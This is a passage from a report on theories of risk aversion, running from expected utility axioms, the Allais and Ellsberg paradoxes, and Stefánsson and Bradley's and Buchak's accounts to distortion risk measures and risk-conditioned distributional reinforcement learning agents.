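- **Independence:** combining each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which one the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent satisfies these four if and only if it maximises the expected utility of whole histories. The utility function can have any shape, so the square-root agent satisfies all four.

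The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes the utility of a step followed by a history equal to the reward for the step plus γ times the utility of the history. In the version without discounting, the agent faces two equally likely histories and must not care which of them a given step is added to. Suppose the step brings 5, one history brings another 5 and the other brings nothing. Adding the step to the first history produces an even chance of 10 or 0. Adding it to the second produces 5 either way. The axiom requires indifference between these, which is neutrality about return. The square-root agent violates the axiom because it assigns the first arrangement an expected utility of 1.58 and the second 2.24. An agent can therefore reject neutrality about return and still satisfy all the usual axioms of expected utility.

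Exponential utility is an exception when the discount factor can differ from one step to the next, as Bowling and colleagues allow. It can then satisfy the fifth axiom if the original rewards are never negative and are not discounted. Adding 1 to the formula above gives 1 − e^(−αG), which ranks options in the same way. With α at 0.1, a reward of 5 becomes a new reward of 0.39 and multiplies the weight of all later rewards by 0.61. Two such rewards in a row come to 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.63, which is the utility of a return of 10. Skalse and Abate keep the discount factor fixed, so this doesn't contradict their result. The same agent can therefore look cautious about the original return and neutral about a new one in which each positive reward makes later rewards count for less.

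Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that subtracts a penalty for variance from its average return. It first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between actions worth 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent chooses 1 after receiving 0 and 0 after receiving 1, so that its total is always 1. They trace the problem to the fifth axiom and say that adding to the state overcomes it. The addition does let the agent remember which reward it received, but variance penalties don't in general correspond to any curved utility. An agent that subtracts the whole variance prefers a sure 0 to an even chance of 4 or 0, because the gamble's average of 2 minus its variance of 4 is less than 0. Nobody who wants more reward and maximises expected utility would have this preference, so the orthodox view cannot explain every kind of caution that engineers build.

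### The gambler and his books

*What is Risk Aversion?* retells the philosopher Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of. He turns down an even chance of having three copies or none, although the gamble would give him 1.5 copies on average. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk averse. The gambler says this is nonsense, since his profession has trained him to be neutral about risk. He refuses because a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him.

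The orthodox view correctly attributes the gambler's choice to his utility for copies of the book, which flattens out after the first. But the story casts doubt on the claim that aversion to risk consists in this flattening. Someone who valued each copy equally but hated gambling might make the same choice, and the orthodox view would describe both people the same way.

One common reply is that people can tell how much they value outcomes only by considering gambles over them. But the gambler doesn't need a precise scale to know that he has no use for a third copy. Another reply is that expected utility theory only represents choices mathematically and isn't meant to explain them. *What is Risk Aversion?* objects that we often want to explain people's choices. We also use the theory to give advice, and advice has to draw on desires that people have before they choose. The paper concedes that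 the complaint needs some way to measure utility that doesn't assume the orthodox view, since otherwise it may be meaningless to say that the gambler and the gamble-hater desire books differently.

### From small bets to large ones

The gambler's story does not show that the orthodox view gets any choices wrong. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that it does, if one assumes that people are cautious about modest bets across a wide range of wealth. Buchak reports three of his results:

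| If someone always refuses an even chance to | then they must also refuse an even chance to |
|---|---|
| lose $100 or gain $110, at any level of wealth | lose $1,000 or gain any amount |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050, at any level of wealth | lose $20,000 or gain any amount |
| lose $100 or gain $105, whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000 | lose $4,000 or gain $635,670, when their wealth is $340,000 |

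Many people would make refusals like those on the left, but hardly anyone would make those on the right.

Someone with a concave utility function refuses the first bet only if the dollars they might gain are worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as the dollars they might lose. If they refuse at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least 1/11 each time their wealth rises by $210. After fifty such rises, or $10,500, an extra dollar is worth less than 1% of what it was. Even an unlimited gain therefore adds only limited utility.

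An exponential agent illustrates this because it is equally cautious at every level of wealth. Suppose α is 0.001 per dollar and the agent's current wealth is counted as zero, which gives it a utility of −1. The first bet has an average utility of −1.0005, so the agent refuses it. Losing $1,000 has a utility of −2.72, and no gain can raise utility above 0, so an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining a billion has an average utility of about −1.36. The agent refuses that bet as well, so a designer who chose α to match people's caution about $100 would get an agent that turned down an even chance of a billion dollars to avoid risking $1,000.

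A defender of the orthodox view can avoid the result by giving up the assumption that people evaluate their total wealth. Rabin suspects that part of the explanation is loss aversion, a tendency to mind losses more than one welcomes equal gains. A loss-averse person's utility curve bends at their current position, which doesn't imply anything so extreme about large stakes. But the bend moves whenever their position changes, so it is not the fixed desire for money that the orthodox view usually describes. Rabin's results count against curvature as a general explanation of everyday caution, but they don't affect cases like that of Alice, who has little use for more than $50.

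### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that no utility curve fits, however it bends. In the version in *What is Risk Aversion?*, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

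Many people prefer A to B and D to C. In Buchak's description, they reason that A and B both probably bring nothing, so A's larger prize is worth its slightly lower chance of winning. But they think that because D guarantees $1 million, C's chance of $5 million doesn't make up for its risk of leaving them with nothing.

Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If the person maximises expected utility, preferring A to B means that

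0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

Preferring D to C means that

u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

The two results contradict each other. The preferences violate independence, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever lottery the person picks. The argument doesn't depend on what utility is, so it is as much a problem for constructivists as for realists.

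One response is that the preferences are irrational. Bowling and colleagues similarly say that human departures from the axioms in general concern how people pursue their goals, not the goals themselves. This response would be convincing if the preferences came from an arithmetic mistake. But people with these preferences think that reducing the risk of getting nothing from 1% to zero matters more than reducing it from 90% to 89%, and that is not obviously a mistake.

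### Describing outcomes more finely

Another response is that the table treats two different outcomes as the same. Someone who draws ticket 1 in lottery C gets nothing after turning down a certain million, and they may find this worse than getting nothing in lottery A. If so, the u(0) in the final line should be lower than the u(0) in the second, and the contradiction disappears.

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2016) develops this response into a general defence of the orthodox view. He first explains why the rule of averaging is worth defending, using an argument based on work by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Its first premise is that people should prefer whichever option they estimate to have more utility. *Buchak on risk and rationality II* gives the analogy of someone who wants only wine, who would be irrational to choose the bottle they estimate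 holds less. The second premise is that an estimate should be an expected value. De Finetti proved that if someone's estimates are not expected values, some other set of estimates is closer to the truth however things turn out.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak illustrates the theorem with two bets on a fair coin, one yielding 100 units of utility only on heads and the other yielding 100 only on tails. Someone who values bets by their average utility values each at 50, while a cautious person might value each at 25. If the coin lands heads, the first person's squared errors total 50² + 50², or 5,000, and the cautious person's total 75² + 25², or 6,250. The totals are the same if it lands tails, so the first person's estimates are better either way.

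This result shows less than it may seem to. Buchak points out that the cautious person's estimates of the two bets are worse when taken together, but that this person doesn't choose an option that turns out worse in every case. The result also depends on how one measures error. Pettigrew says the proof works for a broad range of measures, but plain distance gives both people a total error of 100. The first premise is open to doubt too. An agent can accept 5.5 as the best estimate of the gamble's return, which is the estimate ordinary value learning would give it, and still not base its choice on that number. Someone who rejects the orthodox view already denies that choosing well means choosing the highest estimate. The wine example gives them no reason to change their mind, because it doesn't address how to weigh a bottle that might be full or empty.

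In another post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, Pettigrew fits cautious preferences to the rule of averaging by assigning utility to an outcome together with the act that produced it. Winning 11 in the gamble is then a different outcome from receiving 11 for certain. Its utility is the utility of a certain 11 multiplied by a factor that reflects the agent's attitude to risk. For one cautious agent that values each unit equally, the factor is 0.5 for the win and 1.5 for the loss. The win is worth 5.5 and the loss is still worth 0, so the gamble averages 2.75 and the agent takes the certain 5. With suitable factors, Pettigrew can reproduce every preference that Buchak's theory allows, although her theory changes the weights of probabilities rather than the utilities.

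Buchak's objection to earlier proposals of this kind was that if every act has its own outcomes, one can choose their utilities to fit any preferences. An agent's choices would then be no help in predicting what it would do next. Pettigrew's formula avoids this problem because the agent's attitude to risk and its utilities for outcomes it is sure to get determine all the new utilities. Buchak accepts that the formula is consistent.

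She also objected that outcomes are ends and acts are means, so a theory of how people pursue their ends shouldn't combine both in one desire. Pettigrew replies that people often do care how an outcome comes about. A person may think it worse to kill someone than for someone else to kill the same victim, and that isn't irrational. He suggests that caring whether money came from a safe choice or a risky one is similar. The comparison makes such a desire understandable, but it doesn't show that cautious people have one. Bob, for example, might be just as happy with $100 won on a coin toss as with $100 handed to him, and still not want to toss the coin.

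Buchak later objected that the new utilities don't measure anything recognisable. A utility scale has no natural zero, so adding 10 to every utility should make no difference. In the example, this raises the utility of a certain 11 to 21 and of a certain 0 to 10. Applying the factors then gives the win a utility of 10.5 and the loss a utility of 15. The gamble averages 12.75, which is still less than the 15 for a certain 5, so the agent's choice is the same. But losing now ranks above winning, whereas before it ranked below. If there is a fact about which of the two the agent would rather have happen, these utilities don't track it. Buchak concludes that they combine two separate attitudes, one to outcomes and one to risk.

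Even if the objection fails, redescription changes the orthodox view. On the original view, a cautious agent differs from a bold one only in how much it wants 0, 5 and 11. After redescription, the agent also cares whether its 11 came from a gamble or a certainty, so its desires are no longer only about how much it receives.

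## The view that risk attitudes are desires about chances

Pettigrew makes caution fit expected utility by letting the utility of an outcome depend on the act that produced it. Stefánsson and Bradley take a more direct approach. In *How Valuable are Chances?* (2015), they argue that someone can care about chances for their own sake, and in *What is Risk Aversion?* they build a theory of risk attitudes on this idea. On their theory, an agent that takes the sure 5 may value every unit of return equally and still dislike an even chance of ending with nothing.

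### Chances as objects of desire

The theory extends the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who treated beliefs and desires as attitudes to propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Stefánsson and Bradley add chance propositions, such as "the chance of winning 11 is 0.5", which give objective probabilities. A lottery is a combination of chance propositions, one for each prize. These chances are facts about the world, like the weighting of a coin, so an agent can have beliefs about them and be glad or sorry about them.

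Jeffrey's measure of desire is desirability. Most propositions can come true in several ways. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of those ways, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is if the proposition is true. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the rule in the following form, with V here for desirability and P for the agent's probabilities:

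V(A) = V(A and S₁) × P(S₁ given A) + … + V(A and Sₙ) × P(Sₙ given A)

Exactly one of the cases S₁ to Sₙ must hold. For the 11/0 gamble, the cases are winning and losing:

V(gamble) = 0.5 × V(gamble and 11) + 0.5 × V(gamble and 0)

The weights of 0.5 come from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which someone who knows the chance of an event should be exactly that confident that it will happen.

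### What an even chance of 11 is worth

If winning 11 in the gamble is just as good as receiving 11 for certain, and losing is just as good as receiving 0 for certain, the gamble is worth the average of the two. Jeffrey's rule doesn't require either equality. Suppose an agent values every unit equally, so that 0, 5 and 11 for certain have desirabilities of 0, 5 and 11, but it dislikes leaving its return to luck. Winning 11 in the gamble is therefore worth only 10 to it, and losing is worth −2. The gamble is then worth 4, the average of 10 and −2, so the agent takes the certain 5.

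*The intrinsic value of risky prospects*, a later paper on this theory, shows that the value of any gamble is the sum of an instrumental part and an intrinsic part. The instrumental part depends only on the gamble's possible outcomes, and the intrinsic part depends only on how the gamble distributes the chances. In the example, the instrumental part is 5.5 and the intrinsic part is −1.5. On the orthodox view, the intrinsic part is always zero.

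*What is Risk Aversion?* represents an agent's attitude to risk by a curve of how desirable each chance of a prize is. On the orthodox view this curve is a straight line. For the agent in the example it bends upwards, because going from no chance to an even chance raises desirability by 4 and going from an even chance to certainty raises it by 7. An agent can have different curves for different goods, so a gambler who is neutral about risking money may be very unwilling to risk his health.

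### The Allais choices and the price of a chance

Desires about chances can explain the Allais choices, in which many people prefer lottery A to lottery B but prefer D, the certain $1 million, to C.

Suppose someone values $1 million at 1, $5 million at 1.2 and getting nothing at 0. In the first choice, A's 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.12 and B's 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11. In the second, if chances didn't matter in themselves, C would be worth 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.01, more than the certain million. But if the person values getting nothing at −2 when there was only a 1% chance of it, C is worth 0.99, and they take the million.

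This differs from the suggestion that people would regret having turned down a guaranteed million. Here the small chance of losing makes the loss worse, so someone who received the lottery as a gift, with no alternative, should mind losing just as much as someone who turned down the million.

*What is Risk Aversion?* applies the same idea to prices that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected for chances of winning $100. The median price was $14 for a 5% chance, $36 for a 50% chance and $78 for a 95% chance. People paid more than the average winnings for a small chance and less for a large one. On the chance view, these prices are exchange rates between money and chances of money, so they don't determine how desirable either one is. People might value money in proportion to its amount and chances along an S-shaped curve, or their curves for money and chances might both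 flatten out, at different rates.

### Known and unknown chances

Attitudes to unknown chances provide more evidence about these curves. In an example from *What is Risk Aversion?*, one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but people don't know which. Most people are equally confident that each will land heads. Yet many would pay more for a bet that wins $10 if the fair coin lands heads than for the same bet on the other coin. This preference for known chances is called ambiguity aversion, and the economist Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961.

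The two bets have the same prizes, and the person is equally confident of winning each, so the bets have the same value on the orthodox view. On the chance view, the bet on the fair coin is sure to bring a 50% chance of $10, while the bet on the mystery coin brings either a certainty of $10 or no chance of it. If a certainty of $10 is worth 10 to someone, a 50% chance is worth 6 and no chance is worth 0, they value the first bet at 6 and the second at 5, the average of 10 and 0. A person is therefore averse to ambiguity if raising the chance of $10 from 0 to 50% is worth more to them than raising it from 50% to 100%.

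This is a problem for the cautious agent described earlier, which values the first half of the chance at 4 and the second at 7. If the prize is 11, it values the bet on the mystery coin at 5.5. It therefore prefers the sure 5 to the fair coin but prefers the mystery coin to the sure 5, which is very odd. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because on this theory any agent that values every unit equally and takes the 5 must value the fair gamble at less than 5 but the mystery coin at 5.5.

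*What is Risk Aversion?* makes both kinds of caution possible by letting the curve for money flatten out as well. For the square-root agent, a sure 5 is worth 0.67 times as much as 11. Suppose an even chance of 11 is worth 0.6 times as much. The agent then prefers the sure 5 to the fair coin, and the fair coin to the mystery coin, which is worth 0.5. But it refuses the fair coin only because its desire for money flattens out. Its desire about chances makes it bolder, by raising the fair coin's value from 0.5 to 0.6. So for anyone who prefers the fair coin to the mystery coin, the chance view has to rely on the orthodox explanation for why they refuse simple even gambles.

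Bradley (2015) applies the idea to Ellsberg's problem in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Ellsberg expected many people to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No probability for black fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second above. Bradley uses a version with three balls, one red and two that are each black or yellow, and treats the three possible mixtures as equally likely. The preferences then follow if each additional one-third chance of winning is worth less than the one before.

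A common rival explanation is that people dislike lacking information. If so, they should also avoid unknown chances of *losing* $100. Bradley cites several experiments in which people avoided unknown chances of gains but sought out unknown chances of losses, though he calls the evidence fairly sparse. These results count against the rival explanation but support the chance view less strongly, because that view could also have fitted the opposite result with a differently shaped curve for losses.

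The chance view makes a firmer prediction about people who bet on which mixture the urn contains. Their choice doesn't affect anyone's chance of drawing a winning ball, so Bradley expects them to show no ambiguity aversion, whereas people who simply dislike missing information should still show it. He cites no experiment that tests this.

### Why caution would be a final end

A person may want a high chance of recovery only because they want to recover. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that chances have this instrumental value, but argue that people can also want chances for their own sake. If they are right, an attitude to risk is a non-instrumental desire, and caution is among an agent's final ends, alongside comfort or friendship.

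*What is Risk Aversion?* argues that risk attitudes are desires about chances, starting from a traditional contrast between belief and desire. People try to make their beliefs fit the world and the world fit their desires. Cautious people try to make the world fit their attitude to risk by hedging their bets and turning down gambles, so that attitude is a desire. This is an argument against Buchak, who represents risk attitudes by a separate function that measures neither belief nor desire.

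The argument shows that caution affects how people arrange their affairs, but a rule for choosing could have the same effect. An agent that ranks options by their average return over the worst half of cases will also hedge and turn down gambles. To show that such an agent wants the safer arrangement, one would need a reason, beyond its safe choices, to think it cares about the chances themselves.

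### Rewards that depend on what could happen

The closest counterpart in reinforcement learning is probably Skalse and Abate's modal reward. The comparison is this report's own. An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action. A modal reward also depends on the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, so it can depend on what might happen as well as on what does. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent receives 1 for reaching a goal and −1 if it ever enters a state from which it cannot return to the start, even though it never has to return.

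In the choice between the sure 5 and the gamble, a designer could write a modal reward that gives 5 for the safe action and makes the reward for gambling depend on the chance of winning. Gambling would give a reward of 4 if the chance of winning the 11 were even, and 11 if winning were certain.

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 has two parts:

- For any modal reward and any given transition function, some ordinary reward ranks all ways of acting in the same order.
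- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward does this for every transition function.

The second part follows almost directly from the definition, since a modal reward is vacuous if one ordinary reward gives the same ranking whatever the transition function is. In the example, a designer who knows that the odds are even can produce the same choice with an ordinary reward of 4 for gambling. But if the odds later change and the 11 becomes certain, the modal reward for gambling rises to 11 while the ordinary reward stays at 4, so the agent passes up the prize. To express the instruction "remain able to return" with an ordinary reward, the designer would have to list every state from which return is possible, which requires detailed knowledge of an environment the agent was supposed to explore.

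An agent with a modal reward still maximises an average, as Jeffrey's theory requires. Its caution is part of its reward function, which is where Sripada locates an agent's ends. The comparison has limits because modal rewards cover more than the chances of outcomes. For example, an agent may keep the option of returning to the start without making any outcome more or less likely.

Designers may also want a modal reward for purely instrumental reasons. Skalse and Abate suggest that an agent trained in a simulation should avoid risky states as well as unsafe ones, in case the simulation understates the danger. On Sripada's account, the agent would then have avoiding risky states as a final end, even though the designer wanted it only as a means.

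### Whether a chance matters once the outcome is known

Stefánsson and Bradley describe a driver who gets home and discovers that a wheel was so loose that only luck kept it on. Orthodox theorists would say the risk did the driver no harm, because there was no accident. This answer is an instance of Chance Neutrality, the general principle that the chance of an event no longer matters once one knows whether the event happened.

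Stefánsson and Bradley prove that Chance Neutrality and the Principal Principle together imply Linearity, the rule that a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. If Chance Neutrality holds, V(gamble and 11) equals V(11) and V(gamble and 0) equals V(0), so the formula for the gamble gives the average of the two. An agent that knows the odds, values every unit equally and still takes the 5 must therefore care about the chance even after the gamble is settled, valuing the 11 or the 0 less because it came from the gamble.

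They argue that rationality requires the Principal Principle but not Linearity, because Linearity leads to the absurd refusals of large bets that Rabin described. Rationality therefore cannot require Chance Neutrality either. But someone who finds Chance Neutrality obvious can use the same premises to conclude that rationality does require Linearity. The argument therefore depends a good deal on examples of people who care about past chances.

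One of their examples is a mountaineer who wants to avoid death and injury but sees little worth in a climb without danger. Another is a son who doesn't want a watch but is outraged when his father plans to give it to his sibling. He is satisfied once the father decides to toss a coin for it, because he now has a fair chance.

An opponent can say that the mountaineer really wants excitement and pride, and that the son really wants fairness. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that the mountaineer wouldn't value an equally exciting simulation as highly, and that her pride depends on the value she places on facing real risk. For the son, they say, having a chance is part of being treated fairly. Some people would find a fatal diagnosis harder to accept if the disease strikes only one person in a billion. Stefánsson and Bradley acknowledge that this supports their view only if the news is harder to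 accept because it is worse, and not the other way round.

*Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) points out that the same principle affects a puzzle in the theory of knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if its grounds make it likely enough to be true. If a justified true belief is better than a true belief that was a lucky guess, then the chance of being right still matters even when we know the belief is true.

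These cases make it plausible that people can care about past chances, but it is less clear that ordinary cautious people do. If Buchak's Bob would be just as happy with $100 won on a coin toss as with any other $100, and would be no more upset to end up with nothing after gambling than to end up with nothing some other way, then a desire about chances does not explain his caution.

### Whether any choice could count as rational

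One objection to this view is that desires about chances could justify any preference. For example, someone who prefers a 20% chance of $100 to a 30% chance of it could claim to like long odds. Stefánsson and Bradley agree that unlimited redescription of outcomes would make decision theory trivial, but they consider their approach principled because it adds only chances.

They also accept stochastic dominance, the rule that one shouldn't prefer a lottery to another that is at least as likely to reach or exceed every level of outcome. Someone who cares only about money breaks this rule by choosing the 20% chance. But the mountaineer prefers a climb she might fail to one she is sure to complete, and Stefánsson and Bradley defend her by counting the chances among the goods she wants. The person who likes long odds can use the same defence.

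Bradley defends a related rule in *Chance as a Guide to Life*. When two acts have the same two possible outcomes, one should choose the act that gives the better outcome a higher chance. This rule also applies only when the outcomes of one act are the same as those of the other in every respect that matters to the agent.

The theory rules out some combinations of choices, which answers the charge of triviality. It implies that someone who values every unit equally and thinks heads and tails are equally likely cannot rationally prefer the sure 5 to the fair coin and also prefer the fair coin to the mystery coin. But this combination doesn't seem obviously irrational.

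In *Can redescriptions of outcomes salvage the axioms of decision theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin object more generally to protecting decision theory by redescribing outcomes. They find that redescription nearly meets their requirements in Ellsberg's case, but argue that its defenders should revise the whole decision problem, not just the outcomes. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) count Bradley's account of Ellsberg's problem as an original strategy of this kind.

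Bradley had already responded to the charge that he merely reframes the problem. He points out that Savage's theory requires each outcome's description to include everything the agent cares about. For someone who cares about chances, losing after a one-in-three chance of winning differs from losing when the urn never held a winning ball, so a table that lists only the money is incomplete.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further and rejects any substantial limit on redescription. He argues that the method can still be systematic, for example by treating each outcome as a complete possible world. A choice can conform to expected utility even if the desire behind it is irrational. On this account, someone who wants long odds for their own sake is right to take the 20% chance, and a critic would have to explain what is wrong with that desire.

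## The view that risk attitudes are a way of pursuing ends

Bob values every dollar equally, yet he prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100. Buchak's explanation is that his caution lies in how he goes about getting what he wants. Similarly, an agent might want only return, value every unit of it equally, know the odds, and still take the sure 5 because it prioritizes securing a moderate return over keeping a high one possible.

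### What desires and beliefs leave open

Philosophers usually treat decision theory as an account of taking suitable means to one's ends. An agent's utilities measure how much it values each outcome, and its probabilities measure how likely each act is to bring that outcome about. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that an agent must also decide how much risk of a worse result to accept for the chance of a better one, as when one act guarantees something fairly good and another might lead to something much better.

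Two people may want money equally and agree about every probability. One may still think the best way to get as much as possible is to take a small chance of a large sum, while the other prefers a large chance of a moderate sum. Expected utility theory addresses this difference by requiring everyone to weight each outcome by exactly its probability. Buchak accepts that someone may rationally do this but denies that everyone must, just as rationality doesn't require everyone to want the same things.

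### Risk-weighted expected utility

Consider a gamble with a worse outcome x and a better outcome y, where p is the probability of y. Its expected utility is u(x) + p × [u(y) − u(x)]. The agent is sure of at least u(x), and it adds the possible improvement, weighted by the chance of getting it. Buchak replaces that chance with a function of it:

REU = u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)]

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility, and r is the agent's risk function. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

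Her usual example of a cautious risk function is r(p) = p². This gives an even chance a weight of 0.25, so an agent that values every unit equally values the 11/0 gamble at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and takes the sure 5. Since p² is the probability of winning twice in a row, 2.75 is also what the agent would get on average if it played the gamble twice and kept the worse result. A daring agent with r(p) = √p values the same gamble at about 7.8.

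The philosopher Arif Ahmed, in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, uses an even chance of winning or losing $1 to show how the outcomes are weighted. Someone with the squaring function values this bet at −50 cents. Adding either 67 cents to the losing outcome or $2 to the winning one could persuade them to accept it. Money added to the worse outcome counts three times as much as money added to the better one, although the two outcomes are equally likely.

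For a gamble with many outcomes, the agent ranks them from worst to best. It starts with the utility of the worst and adds each step up, weighted by the risk function of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, and so on. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of someone choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up may fail (probability 0.2, utility 1), do moderately well (0.5, utility 4), do very well (0.29, utility 6) or succeed amazingly (0.01, utility 7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's. To apply the new formula, we note that the start-up guarantees 1, with an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2 and a 1% chance of another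 1. With the squaring function, it is worth

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

With the square-root function, it is worth 4.88. The first person takes the stable job and the second joins the start-up, although they agree about every utility and probability.

The economist John Quiggin proposed a formula of this shape in 1982 to describe how people choose. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, says that Buchak's version is formally identical, but that her aim is to describe how people may *rationally* choose.

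### The Allais choices and modest bets

The new formula fits the Allais choices, in which many people prefer lottery A (a 10% chance of $5 million) to B (an 11% chance of $1 million), but D (a certain $1 million) to C (a 10% chance of $5 million and an 89% chance of $1 million). Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of v. With the squaring function:

- A is worth 0.01v and B is worth 0.0121, so the person prefers A if v is above 1.21.
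- C is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 × (v − 1) and D is worth 1, so the person prefers D if v is below 2.99.

With squared probabilities, any v between 1.21 and 2.99 produces both preferences, whereas under expected utility no v does. This is because squaring gives the step from 99% to certainty a weight of 0.0199 and the step from 10% to 11% a weight of only 0.0021. Someone who values every dollar equally has a v of 5, which is too high for squaring to produce the Allais preferences, but cubing the probabilities does.

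The formula also avoids the absurd refusals that Rabin derived from concave utility. Someone who values every dollar equally and squares probabilities refuses an even chance to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich they are, but accepts an even chance to lose $1,000 if the possible gain is more than $3,000.

### Caution without pessimism

An agent with the squaring function gives losing the 11/0 gamble a weight of 0.75. Buchak rules out reading this weight as a belief that the agent will probably lose, because one of her axioms requires the agent's probabilities to stay the same whatever is at stake. A pessimist thinks heads less likely whenever heads pays well, but Buchak's cautious agent doesn't mind which side of a fair coin carries the prize. If the coin is biased, it always wants the larger prize on the likelier side.

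The axiom Buchak gives up concerns trade-offs. Suppose someone will accept $20 less on tails in exchange for $10 more on heads when heads is the worse outcome. Expected utility theory requires them to accept the same exchange when tails is the worse outcome. Buchak doesn't, because the exchange now lowers the minimum. She compares accepting only the first exchange to thinking it fair to take $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the reverse. Preferences that satisfy her remaining axioms determine a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and utilities that are unique except for the choice of scale.

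### Weighting the quantiles

Distributional agents are designed to separate their beliefs about possible returns from the weight they give those returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that learning supplies the return distribution, and that another rule must turn this distribution into a single number that reflects an attitude to risk.

Many of these rules are distortion risk measures, which rank the possible returns from worst to best and average them with weights that depend only on rank. Let Z(τ) be the return at the quantile fraction τ. Averaging Z(τ) over all fractions between 0 and 1 gives the ordinary average. A distortion risk measure instead averages Z(ψ(τ)), where the function ψ maps each fraction to another. If ψ lowers the fractions, bad returns count for more and the agent is cautious.

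This is Buchak's formula in another form, at least for an agent that values every unit equally. Easwaran rewrites her theory to give each outcome a weight equal to r applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus r applied to the probability of doing better. If r squares probabilities, winning the gamble has a weight of 0.25 and losing has a weight of 0.75. A quantile agent with one estimate at 0 and another at 11 would use the same weights.

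The most widely used of these measures is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. For CVaR, ψ(τ) = ατ, so the agent uses only the lowest part of the distribution. When α is 0.5, CVaR is the worst-half average from earlier examples, and the gamble scores 0 while the safe option scores 5. When α is 0.75, the worst cases include all the losses and half of the wins, so the gamble scores 3.67. The agent gambles only if α is above about 0.92.

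CVaR doesn't quite fit Buchak's idea of means-end reasoning. Easwaran takes that idea to require that an improvement in any possible outcome carry some weight, even if less than the outcome's probability. An agent using CVaR with α at one half ignores the better half of the cases, so it is indifferent between a gamble that pays 11 or 0 and one that pays 1,100 or 0. This would be hard to describe as a strategy for getting return.

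One remedy is to include the ordinary average in the score. In *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Théate and Ernst (2022) score each action by a weighted mixture of its average return and a measure of its worst cases, such as CVaR. With a weight of three-quarters on the average and one-quarter on worst-half CVaR, the 11/0 gamble scores 4.125, so the agent takes the 5. A gamble that paid 1,100 or 0 would score 412.5, so the agent would take the gamble. Théate and Ernst change only how the agent selects actions, not the rest of the learning algorithm.

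### Agents with an adjustable setting

Implicit quantile networks made it easy to vary the risk measure. To choose by CVaR at 0.25, for example, the agent multiplies each random fraction by 0.25 before giving it to the network. In 2018, Dabney and colleagues used such changes to study cautious and daring play in Atari games, training each agent for one measure at a time.

In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) removed that limit by making the risk setting an input to the agent. Their robot drives through a series of waypoints and loses 10 units of reward if it hits something. In each training run, the program drew a setting at random and supplied it along with the sensor readings, so the robot learned to act on any setting. In a test where the robot had only a tenth of its distance readings, collisions per simulated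 run rose with the CVaR fraction, from 0.19 at 0.25 to 0.55 at 1 (the plain average). When the robot could see only ahead, the pattern was less regular, with 0.67 collisions at 0.25, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.15 at 1.

Choi and colleagues also tried a second measure, with ψ(τ) = 1 − √(1 − τ) at one of its settings. This is Buchak's standard example, the squaring function, since it gives the best fraction p of returns a weight of p². A real robot using this setting drove through an office. It completed the course without a collision in one direction and bumped into something once in the other.

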